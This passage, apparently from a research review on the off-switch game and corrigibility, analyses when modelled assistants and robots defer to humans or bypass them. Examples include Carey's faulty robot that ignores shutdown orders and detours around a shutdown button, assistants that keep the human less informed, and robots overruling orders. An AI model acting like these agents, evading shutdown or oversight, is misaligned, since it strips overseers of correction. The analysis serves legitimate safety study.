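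They also modeled bounded rationality without randomness. The human declines to choose whenever two options differ by less than some threshold, so waiting yields a pair of possible payoffs, minus a penalty for her imprecision. A cautious robot can judge the pair by the worse payoff, and a more permissive one by the better payoff. Again, a rational human is always worth waiting for, but the robot waits for a boundedly rational one only if its uncertainty makes up for her imprecision. A robot without uncertainty does slightly better than before, because it has reason to bypass her only when the options are too close for her to tell apart.

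In 1,000 simulated games, the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, defer or do nothing. Robots that kept only the single best-fitting estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Robots that kept a range of estimates sometimes did, and how roughly they approximated the range made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues note that the result depends only on whether the robot's learned belief includes uncertainty, and that a robot with no uncertainty behaves the same way even if its estimate is wrong. They compare the single estimate to the output of a standard neural network and recommend methods that represent uncertainty.

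### Misjudging how reliable the human is

All of these calculations use the assistant's estimate of Alice's reliability, which may be wrong in either direction. In the following cases its prior over the hotel is correct and only its estimate of her error rate is off:

| Range of U | Error rate the assistant assumes | Alice's real error rate | What the assistant does | What this is really worth | Best choice |
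|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 35% | 5% | Books at once | 10 | Wait, 16.7 |
| −60 to 40 | 35% | 5% | Switches itself off | 0 | Wait, 6.7 |
| −40 to 60 | 5% | 40% | Waits | 7.6 | Book at once, 10 |
| −60 to 40 | 5% | 40% | Waits | −2.4 | Switch itself off, 0 |

An assistant that overestimates Alice's errors bypasses her needlessly, and it might overestimate them even if it is careful. Two of the hotels, one near the sea and the other near her sister, may be incomparable for her, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a human forced into such choices will look boundedly rational to the robot. The robot then mistakes a feature of her preferences for noise, and it has less reason to ask her about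 anything.

An assistant that underestimates Alice's errors keeps asking her but trusts her approval too much. In the last row, it believes that after a "yes" there is only a 7% chance that she would dislike the hotel, when the real chance is 50%. It expects to gain 6.7 by waiting but actually loses 2.4. Its off switch works perfectly throughout, yet Alice would have been better off if the assistant had shut itself down.

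Neth doubts that it is feasible or wise for designers to build in this second mistake, even though, by Theorem 1, an agent that assumes humans never err always waits. A realistic picture of human psychology helps an agent in many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. An agent that assigned zero probability to misleading signals would do badly at these tasks, so he thinks nobody is likely to use it for anything critical.

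Milli and colleagues studied the effect of a wrong β in a repeated setting, where a human gives an order each round and the robot updates its estimate of her preferences before deciding whether to obey. The robot that would be optimal with a correct model combines its prior with her orders. It relies mostly on the prior if it thinks she is nearly random and mostly on her orders if it thinks she is nearly rational, so its behaviour is sensitive to a wrong β. A robot that ignores the prior and adopts whatever preferences make her orders most probable takes the same actions whichever β it assumes, because a wrong β only scales its estimate and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers might prefer this robot, although it is not optimal when the model is right.

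Their proof covers a human who is noisily rational, and they acknowledge that people aren't. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew what kind of irrationality a human had with robots that assumed noisy rationality by default. The wrong assumption damaged the robots' inferences far more than the irrationality did. One simulated human was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a much larger one farther away. Her mistakes aren't random, so no value of β describes her, and a robot that took her for noisily rational would infer that the nearer reward was worth about as much to her as the larger one.

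Overestimating a human's errors is also harder to discover than underestimating them. An assistant that acts on Alice's bad approvals can notice that she regrets the bookings, but one that has stopped asking her gets no evidence that she is more reliable than it thought.

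## What changes when the human knows less than the agent, or asking has a price?

The error threshold matters when a human sometimes answers badly. But even if the human reasons perfectly and the agent's model is correct, the agent can have a reason not to wait for her. It may know something she doesn't, or its questions may take up her time.

### The File Deletion Game

In the original game, the assistant knows nothing relevant that Alice doesn't also know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Chance picks a state of the world and each player sees only part of it, while the moves and the shared payoff stay the same. The paper looks for the pair of policies, one rule of behaviour for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff.

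In their main example, Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
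|---|---|---|
| Alice has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Alice has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files. Running nothing is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, Alice has to decide from her version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The code therefore runs in two of the four equally likely cases, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

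Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking but asks about modern code. Alice answers as before, and the code runs in every case except the crash, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only best pair of policies. If the assistant asked about legacy code, Alice would reasonably refuse it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, because she can't tell it from the kind that crashes her computer.

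Theorem 1 rules out this outcome in the original game. Garber and colleagues explain that only the assistant lacks information in that game, whereas here each player knows something the other doesn't.

### Who should decide?

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observations reveal. The assistant loses nothing by always waiting for Alice if its own observations are redundant, and nothing by never waiting if hers are. Neither player has to know the whole state for this to hold. In the original game, the assistant's observations are redundant because Alice knows everything it knows, as well as her own preferences.

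If one player can share what it observes, the other may be able to decide alone. In the File Deletion Game, if the assistant can tell Alice which code it has, she can make the decision, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The payoff is also 2 if she instead tells the assistant her version number and it decides. A designer who wants the human to decide should therefore focus on getting the AI to report to the human. Alice is guaranteed the same payoff only if the report is complete, which is easy with two kinds of code but much harder for a system that has read a million lines of it.

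### Why partial remedies can backfire

One might expect an assistant to defer more as the human learns more, even if she doesn't learn everything. Garber and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

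At first, Alice sees only the first digit of her version number. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, the assistant always asks, and the expected payoff is 1. Then she learns to read the full number, and her best policy is now to approve on 1.1 as well and refuse only on 1.0. That policy is right for type B code but exactly wrong for type A. For type A code, the expected payoff from asking falls from 1 to 1/3, while running the code without asking yields 2/3, so the assistant stops asking about type A. Alice is better off because the overall expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she controls fewer of the decisions.

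Taking information away from the assistant can have the same effect. In another example, it offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code and sees whether there are few, some or many. A novice always benefits, but an expert benefits only if there are many, since the fixes can introduce new bugs. An assistant that can tell all three cases apart asks unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. For an expert, fixing the bugs without asking is worth −1 with some bugs and +2 with many, so on average going ahead is beneficial.

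Limited communication can also make an assistant less deferential. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that can be in any of three situations, one much more common than the others. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell Alice which of the rare situations it is in, and it acts without asking in the common one. If it has three messages, it can report every situation and always asks again. With the paper's payoffs, always asking does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie in favor of acting without asking. The paper also gives an example in which the assistant asks less because Alice can send fewer messages.

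In all these games, the human can learn something from being asked. If Alice knows that the assistant runs legacy code unasked, she can infer from its question that the code is modern. But the unexpected results don't depend on such inferences. Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can still make the AI wait less when she ignores what the question implies. Such a human can even do worse with more information, which gives an assistant that shares her payoff a reason to keep her less informed.

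These examples prove that the effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. They argue that an assistant that bypasses Alice only when this raises her expected payoff can still be a concern, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. The policy that maximises it therefore isn't always the one people would want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which sets out a scheme of separate utility terms, builds on an adapted version of this game.

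### The price of a question

So far, Alice's answers have been free. If each answer costs her *c* points of time and attention, the assistant asks a rational Alice only if min(G, L) is greater than *c*. At a price of one point, the assistant with the range from −40 to 60 still asks, because her answer is worth 8. The one with the range from −10 to 90 books at once, because her answer is worth only 0.5. If she also errs at rate ε, the condition becomes

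min(G, L) − ε(G + L) > *c*.

A 1% error rate reduces the confident assistant's gain from asking to 0.09, so almost any price is then enough to stop it.

Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for communication to their signalling game and found that a robot certain of the human's preferences then never defers to her, even if she is fully rational. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages to the robot. That helps if the penalty is a design choice, but a busy person's attention is scarce even without one.

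A price on asking also weakens the protection that a rational human provides against a wrong prior. When asking was free, the assistant that believed the range was −10 to 90 still asked, and Alice got 18 although the true range was −40 to 60. At a price of one point, it books without asking, and she gets 10 instead of the 17 she would have got if it had asked.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combined a penalty for asking with private information on both sides. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so given what she knows, its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking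 her carries a penalty of 100. The robot assigns only a 50% probability to her wanting to stop a hazardous grab.

If the operator relies on her prior, she will approve the grab even if the robot asks. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. If both instead understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from its question what the sensors detected, and she stops the grab. With this convention, the robot should ask if the chance that she would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. Averaged over sound and unsound shelves, the convention is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking.

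The convention works only because the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves. If it asked every time, the operator would learn nothing from its questions, and she would go back to her estimate of 49 and approve. This failure differs from the one in the File Deletion Game, where acting without asking raised the payoff. Here the missing question makes both players worse off, and neither can fix that alone in a single round.

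Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from toppled shelves, but only after the damage is done. Tong also considers a robot that asks even though the operator will approve the first grab without scrutiny, so that she takes its next question seriously. If she needs one round to learn this, asking beats never asking when the chance that she would object exceeds 12% divided by the weight the players give to the next round relative to the current one. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong has not worked out the best policy over many rounds.

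### Switching off for good

Tong's operator can stop one grab without ending the robot's work. A permanent off switch would end that work, so an agent would have the same reason to resist it as Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

Suppose an assistant books Alice's dinner on each of 100 evenings at one of two restaurants. Each restaurant is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her per evening, and only she knows the values. On the first evening the assistant proposes one, and she tells it to switch off. It now knows that this restaurant is bad but has learned nothing about the other. If it obeys, the remaining evenings are worth 0. If it books nothing tonight and proposes the other restaurant tomorrow, it has a 50% chance of 99 good dinners, for an expected value of 49.5. So it stays on, even though Alice is rational and asking her does not reduce the payoff.

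The problem arises because she can reject the proposed restaurant only by telling the assistant to switch off. Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this by letting her reject the proposal and leave the assistant running. If she still tells it to switch off, it can infer that the other restaurant is bad too, because otherwise she would have said "wait", so it has nothing to gain by staying on.

This inference requires Alice to know what else the assistant might propose. If it has found a third restaurant she has never heard of, the assistant learns nothing about that restaurant from her instruction and again has a reason to stay on. The repair is therefore weakest where the agent knows more than the human, the situation Garber and colleagues describe.

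Longer tasks also make human error more likely. Suppose Alice misjudges one step in fifty, and one misjudged step is enough to spoil her verdict on a whole plan. She will then misjudge about a third of 20-step plans, which is above the 30.8% error rate at which the assistant with the range from −40 to 60 stops asking. The assistant could bring her error rate back to 2% by asking about each step, but it would then need 20 answers instead of one. If the 8 points at stake are spread evenly over the plan, each answer is worth at most 0.4 points, so the assistant will stop asking if the price of an answer is half a point.

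Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied how an agent and a human might learn where to spend their limited attention. At each step, the agent acts or asks, while the human trusts it or oversees. Both lose points for unsafe actions and a few points for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati proved that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, then one such pair loses the fewest points for asking and overseeing, and neither player can reduce that loss alone without giving up safety.

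The first experiment used a grid world containing lava, which the agent had not encountered in its original training. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 for each act of asking or overseeing. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely while intervening on about 28% of steps, down from about half at the start. In the second experiment, two language models were trained on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

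This is close to how an agent should behave under the theory, but a second language model played the human, and the researchers had written the risks and penalties into the training environment. The agent learned to ask about dangers they had marked, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would ask about ones they had missed.

### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be perfectly corrigible but nearly useless. When asking has drawbacks, the best agent acts without asking when it is fairly sure and asks when it is in real doubt, so it fails a strict test of corrigibility.

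Many of these failures are mild. When Alice rejects a restaurant on the first evening, the assistant that ignores the off switch books nothing and makes another suggestion. An agent that doesn't ask before a routine task may still stop when someone tells it to. It therefore makes sense to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree, and to ask how far an agent can depart from the strict standard before it risks serious harm. These models don't establish where that point lies.

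A correct model doesn't guarantee a mild failure. Tong's robot shares the operator's payoff and knows the shelf will fall, but it goes ahead because it expects her to approve the grab anyway.

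## What happens when the agent's prior or reward function is wrong?

If Alice never makes mistakes, a wrong prior does little harm, because an assistant that thinks there is any chance she dislikes the hotel will ask her. When she sometimes makes mistakes, though, the assistant uses its prior to decide whether to ask. A wrong prior can then lead the assistant not to ask, so Alice doesn't get the chance to correct that prior.

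### A small expected gain and a large real loss

Neth's hotel shows how bad this can get. His assistant believes that U lies between −10 and 90 and that Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time. It therefore books without asking. Neth doesn't work out what happens if the belief about U is false, so the figures below extend his example and are not his own. Suppose the truth is the mirror image, and hotels like this one are worth between −90 and 10 to people like Alice:

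| | What the assistant expects | What happens on average |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | −40 |
| Wait for Alice | 39.68 | −0.32 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The assistant acts without letting Alice veto its choice, for an expected gain of 0.32, and she ends up 39.68 worse off than if it had waited. The loss is 124 times the gain, so designers who thought there was more than a 0.8% chance that they had the range backwards would want the assistant to ask.

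Hearing Alice's answer wouldn't help if the assistant could still ignore it. She would refuse about 88% of these hotels, but the assistant would book them anyway because its prior would outweigh each refusal.

A smaller error in the prior can also do damage. If the true range is −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 points and waiting is worth 17.48, so the assistant loses about 7.5 points by not waiting, when it expected to gain a third of a point.

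Confidence does more harm here than inaccuracy. Suppose the true range is −90 to 10, but the assistant believes it is −40 to 60, which puts the average hotel 50 points too high. This assistant still asks, because it tolerates an error rate of up to 30.8%, and Alice loses only 0.32 on average.

### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a mistake in the reward function itself. In his game, the human gives the robot an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

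A robot with the right formula does well in this game. It assumes that the human gives the wrong order less than 1% of the time, so it obeys whichever order she gives. An order for the safe option makes it almost certain that θ is 1, and an order for the risky one makes it almost certain that θ is 0.

Carey then supposed that in one robot out of ten the programmers had made a sign error, so that the robot's formula for the value of the risky option is 2 + 52θ. This robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever θ is.

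The human can't correct the robot by giving it orders, because her orders only give it evidence about θ, and the risky option looks better to it whether θ is 0 or 1. An order to take the safe option doesn't change the robot's estimate of θ. By its formula, a sensible human would order the risky option in both cases, so the robot treats any other order as a slip, which is equally likely at either value of θ. The order would carry information only if the robot gave some probability to the correct formula.

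This robot, like the assistant whose prior runs from 10 to 90, has ruled out every case in which the human would be right to object. It also allows for a small rate of human error, so it has a positive reason not to let her decide.

The agent is uncertain about θ and correctly gives each value a 50% probability, but a part of the formula that it treats as known is wrong.

The human's average outcome, if she gives sensible orders, is as follows:

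| θ | Robot's formula | Probability | Robot's choice | Worth to the human | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 50% | Risky | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | Risky | −50 | −2.5 |

The total is −1.05. Carey's argument relies only on the bottom row, which contributes −2.5. Because nothing in the game is worth more than 2, the human has no strategy that can make the average positive. A robot that always took the safe option would get 1.

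The total is sensitive to the numbers Carey chose. If the sign error affected one robot in a hundred, the game would be worth about 1.25, which is better than always playing safe. But a robot with the error would still ignore orders just as completely.

### Adding a shutdown button

Carey next gave the human a shutdown button. After the robot has chosen the risky option, but before it does any harm, she can order it to shut down, which has a payoff of 0. The faulty robot expects a payoff of at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order, and the total still includes the −2.5.

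The result changes if the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the robot always obeys that order whatever its formula recommends. The human can then order the safe option at the start, and order a shutdown if the robot turns up at the button anyway. A working robot follows the first order, for a payoff of 1. A faulty robot ignores it, reaches the button and shuts down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She doesn't have to know in advance which robot she has, because only a faulty one reaches the button.

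In the next version, the robot can reach the risky option by a route that avoids the button. The faulty robot knows that it must shut down if ordered to, and that the human sometimes gives orders the robot considers mistaken. Going through the button would risk losing a payoff of at least 2, so the robot takes the other route, and the result is again −2.5. Carey also tried compensating the robot for shutting down, but the success of this depended on details such as whether the detour slightly lowered or slightly raised the robot's payoff.

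Hard-coding helped because the robot's response to a shutdown order no longer depended on the faulty formula. It stopped helping when the robot could use that formula beforehand to decide whether to be near the button.

### What a shutdown button is for

Without disputing the theorems about the off-switch game, Carey pointed out that they assume the robot weighs the evidence correctly, which a robot with a wrong formula or a wrong prior doesn't do. Its beliefs won't settle on the truth however many orders it receives, so disobeying those orders can leave the human worse off. He wrote that a wrong prior could produce the same failures as a sign error, and that a mistake in how much the robot values the future could produce related ones.

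His main argument is that people want a shutdown button for the case in which every other assurance has failed, such as when a system is ignoring its operators for a reason nobody has worked out. The off-switch theorems apply if the designers have got the prior and the reward function exactly right, which is when the button matters least.

Carey argued that for the theorems to protect people in general, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values takes far too much computation, so designers would have to rely on approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and let the agent learn the right things in every future situation where its values might be wrong. Otherwise, he concluded, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

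Carey accepted that some part of the system has to work for any shutdown button to work. He wanted that part to be a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would still shut the system down if they had made large errors everywhere else. According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's work, a system that learns its reward function still needs additional lines of defence against unintended failures. Nine years later, *The Veto Variable* cites Carey for the point that an agent with a wrong prior can stay incorrigible inside the framework meant to prevent this.

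### Reward errors in practice

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers were training GPT‑2, a language model, to continue text in ways that human labelers preferred, and they introduced the bug while reorganising the code.

Flipping the sign of the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model's writing close to ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluently while it pursued the opposite of what the labelers wanted. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

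The labelers' feedback was accurate throughout, but because the reward's sign was wrong, a low rating counted in a text's favour. Similarly, the human's orders in Carey's game are sound, but the formula that processes them is wrong. OpenAI suggested letting every labeler halt the training, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. Like Carey's hard-coded shutdown, such a cord works outside the reward. The episode supports his premise that such errors happen and go unnoticed, but not the rest of his argument, since GPT‑2 was not choosing whether to obey a shutdown order.

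Larger and more recent systems have had reward errors too. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Claude Mythos model's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already had a smaller error of the same type. In these cases the designers were wrong about what their reward function was scoring, rather than having reversed its sign.

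### Obedience and value

Carey's robot fails because of a single gross error. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues had examined a more ordinary error, in which the robot's model of human preferences leaves something out. Carey adapted his game from theirs, in which the human gives an order every round and the robot chooses whether to follow it.

They measured a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the human's order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the human's own decisions, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

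Suppose Alice chooses between two hotels worth 2 and 0 to her, and her noise level β is 2. She will order the better hotel about 73% of the time. An assistant that always obeys gets her an average value of 1.46. One that knows her preferences gets her 2, but it has to overrule her the other 27% of the time. If her β is 4, she orders the better hotel only 62% of the time, and the advantage of overruling her mistakes grows from 0.54 to 0.76.

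Milli and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the robot's model is right. The best possible robot starts from a correct prior, updates it on the human's orders, and takes the action with the highest expected value. In every round, it does at least as well on average as a robot that simply obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the larger its eventual advantage over the obedient robot, though that advantage takes longer to reach because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

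In their simulations, the robot chose from ten actions in each round. Each action had ten features, numbers that could stand for things like a hotel's price or its distance from the sea, and the human's preferences were ten weights on those features. The researchers drew the weights and features at random from bell curves and set β to 2.

These tests simulated a maximum-likelihood learner, which ignores its prior and relies only on the human's orders, rather than the more complex best possible robot. As in the theory, it earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, and its obedience declined as it learned.

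When the model may be wrong, the simpler robot has two advantages. It acts the same way whatever β it assumes, unlike the best possible robot, and it is the most obedient of all such learners at the start. The weights that make a first order most probable are ones under which that order is the best choice, so the robot carries it out. A robot that consults a prior may overrule even the first order.

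### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues considered it almost certain that a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences would be incorrect. They therefore repeated the simulations with robots that had the wrong list of features. Some robots lacked features that the human cared about, and others tracked additional features that made no difference to her:

| Robot's list of features | Obedience | Value compared with always obeying |
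|---|---|---|
| Correct | Falls as the robot learns | Higher |
| Irrelevant features added | Higher than with the correct list | Higher, and eventually as high as with the correct list |
| Relevant features missing | Lower than it should be | Can be lower |

This example shows why a missing feature makes a robot disobedient. Alice has a bad knee and wants a hotel with a lift, but the assistant's list covers only price, noise and distance from the sea. On those three, hotel A is worth 2 to her and hotel B is worth 0. But B has a lift, worth 3 to her, and A doesn't. With β at 2, she orders B about 62% of the time.

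An assistant that has correctly learned how much she cares about price, noise and the sea, but doesn't consider the lift, will treat her orders for B as mistakes and book A every time, which gives her a value of 2. If it always obeyed her, she would average 2.62. If it considered the lift, it would overrule her only in the 38% of cases when she orders A by mistake, and she would get 3.

More evidence doesn't fix this. As the assistant sees more bookings, it learns the three weights it knows about more accurately and becomes more confident that her orders for B are mistakes. The researchers wrote that the autonomy advantage can easily turn into "rebellion regret".

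An extra feature does much less harm. If the assistant also tracks the colour of each hotel's front door, it will eventually learn that Alice doesn't care about the colour and give that feature a weight close to zero. Until then, the colour is one more possible explanation for an order that the assistant would otherwise dismiss, so the assistant obeys more often. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers who want a robot to err on the side of obedience should give it a more complex model than they think it needs.

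This is useful advice, but it helps only with features that someone thought to include. An assistant whose list includes door colours and wallpaper patterns but not lifts is still missing the feature that matters. The simulated human was also easy to model, because it was noisily rational and its preferences were a simple weighted sum. Real people may depart from the robot's model in ways that no list of features captures.

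The advice could have helped with Carey's sign error, but only if the designers had seen in advance that they might get the sign wrong. In Milli and colleagues' game, each weight can be positive or negative, so the robot learns from the human's orders whether she likes or dislikes a feature. Carey's robot could have learned the sign in front of the 52 the same way if it had treated that sign as another unknown.

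### Testing the model before relying on it

A robot may be able to notice that its model is wrong even if it can't tell what is missing. For example, the assistant above believes U lies between −10 and 90, but the true range is −90 to 10. If it had to ask Alice about its first ten hotels, it would expect her to refuse about one, and she would refuse about nine. Under the assistant's beliefs, the chance of nine or more refusals is about one in 29 million. If it didn't have to ask, it would book all ten without asking and never see this evidence.

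Milli and colleagues proposed a test along these lines, which relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood learner obeys the first order it receives. During a "burn-in" period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations, the robot obeys every order. It also works out what it would have done if each order had been the only one it had ever received. If its list of features is adequate, that action should match the order nearly every time. If there are too many mismatches, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and obeys all later orders. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of the human's preferences.

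A disagreement arises when no set of weights could make the human's order the best choice. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 on quietness and also −1, 0 and 1 on closeness to the sea. However much Alice likes or dislikes quiet and the sea, the middle hotel can't be better than both the others. If she orders it, either she made a mistake or the hotel has something the assistant doesn't track, such as a lift. One such order means little, but several in ten are a warning that the assistant's model may be missing something.

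In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test, and robots with a complete list did equally well either way. A robot that uses a prior can't be checked as simply, because it may have a good reason to disobey a first order. This also makes the theoretically best robot harder to protect against a wrong model than a cruder one.

Carey objected that the test can pass a robot whose model is badly wrong. In his example, the human can choose a better action or a worse one, but the robot's model treats them as a single action. She always chooses the better one. The robot records that she took "the action", as it predicted, and concludes that its model is perfect. When the burn-in ends, it takes "the action" itself, but repeatedly performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders. An assistant whose database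 had merged two hotels with the same name in different towns would make the same kind of mistake.

The objection shows that the test isn't a general safeguard, and Milli and colleagues offered it only as a way to detect missing features. The test would catch the sign error in Carey's main game if the human could give some orders first. When θ is 1, she would keep ordering the safe option, which no value of θ can justify under the faulty formula. The robot would be unable to explain any of her orders, and it would keep obeying her.

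The test also has a weakness that seems more serious in practice. It covers only the situations that come up during the burn-in, so a short burn-in is likely to miss rare but harmful ones. Suppose Alice is suing the owner of one hotel chain and none of her first ten bookings involves that chain. The assistant will pass the test and stop deferring, and the eleventh booking may be worth −500 to her. A longer burn-in makes this less likely, but it also delays the point at which the assistant becomes more useful than one that only follows orders.

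### Does every method fail if someone builds it wrongly?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that any safety method fails if someone implements it wrongly. A hard-coded shutdown can have a bug, and engineers can verify the wrong property of a module. Carey himself shows that a shutdown that always works when triggered may still be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also stated openly that their robot starts with correct beliefs.

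The reply is correct, though limited, and it counts against using Carey's paper to argue for replacing assistance games with a design that doesn't depend on getting anything right. No such design is available. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a scheme that keeps deference separate from the agent's ordinary task reward, but designers would still have to learn each part of the reward accurately.

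But methods differ in how much designers have to get right, and in whether the error that causes harm also disables the safeguard. In Carey's game, the same sign error makes the robot choose the harmful option and disregard the order to stop. If the robot instead had a separate switch that it couldn't avoid and that failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, harm would require both failures. It would then occur in 0.5% of games instead of 5%, and its contribution to the average would shrink from −2.5 to −0.25. The switch would fail as often as the programmers who wrote the formula, but it would help because its failures would be independent of theirs.

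Deference that comes from uncertainty isn't independent of the agent's errors, because the agent uses the same beliefs and reward function to decide whether to defer as it does to decide what to do. An agent whose prior is wide and gives real weight to bad outcomes is least affected, since it asks even when its best guess is far off. The problem is most serious when the agent is confident, which is also when its designers are least likely to be watching closely.

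Carey thought it quite feasible to describe, within the assistance-game framework, an agent with no incentive to remove or ignore a small shutdown module under a broad range of errors, but he didn't construct one. The requirement is demanding because the agent must lack that incentive even under reward functions nobody intended it to have.

Neth thinks this creates a general dilemma for any attempt to prove that an AI system will defer. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, yield strong theorems that may not apply to the systems people build, while weak assumptions apply to more systems but prove much less. He allows that some intermediate assumptions might yield strong theorems that also apply to real systems, but he thinks too little is known about future AI agents to tell.

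Milli and colleagues concluded that, in the long run, robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders, because a robot with a good model can do better than one that always obeys. Until then, they advised designers to choose approximations that err on the side of obedience and hold up when the model is wrong. Following this advice means giving up a known amount of value, the 0.54 that the obedient assistant loses when Alice's β is 2, in exchange for protection against losses that the robot's own model can't predict. Someone also has to decide when the model has become good enough, and the robot's own confidence is a poor guide to that.

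## Does deference survive once the agent has learned all it can?

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model obeys fewer orders as it learns, which does no harm because it is learning the true objective. If the robot's prior leaves out the true objective, evidence can make it just as confident in whichever wrong objective best fits that evidence.

### How evidence makes an agent sure of something false

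Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a Bayesian learner's probabilities change as data accumulate. If the learner's model is correct, the probabilities concentrate on the true value. If the model is incorrect, they become confined to a set of values that depends on the model, the range of the prior and the real source of the data. This set can contain several values, and the probabilities may keep shifting among them indefinitely.

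Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. Among the possibilities the prior allows, the probabilities concentrate near those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a possibility predicts the data than the truth does.

This example illustrates the theorem with figures that don't come from these papers. Alice dislikes large resorts, but she approves half of the resorts her assistant proposes because she often taps "yes" without reading. Under the assistant's model, she either likes resorts and approves 75% of them, or dislikes them and approves 10%.

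An approval is 7.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second (0.75/0.10), so it multiplies the odds that she likes resorts by 7.5. A rejection is 3.6 times as likely in the second case (0.90/0.25), so it divides the odds by 3.6. The two answers are equally common, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by ½ ln 7.5 − ½ ln 3.6, or about 0.367 per answer. If the assistant starts with even odds and exactly half of the answers are rejections, the odds develop like this:

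| Answers so far | Odds that Alice likes resorts | Odds after one more rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 39 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,540 to 1 | 428 to 1 |
| 40 | 2.4 million to 1 | 660,000 to 1 |

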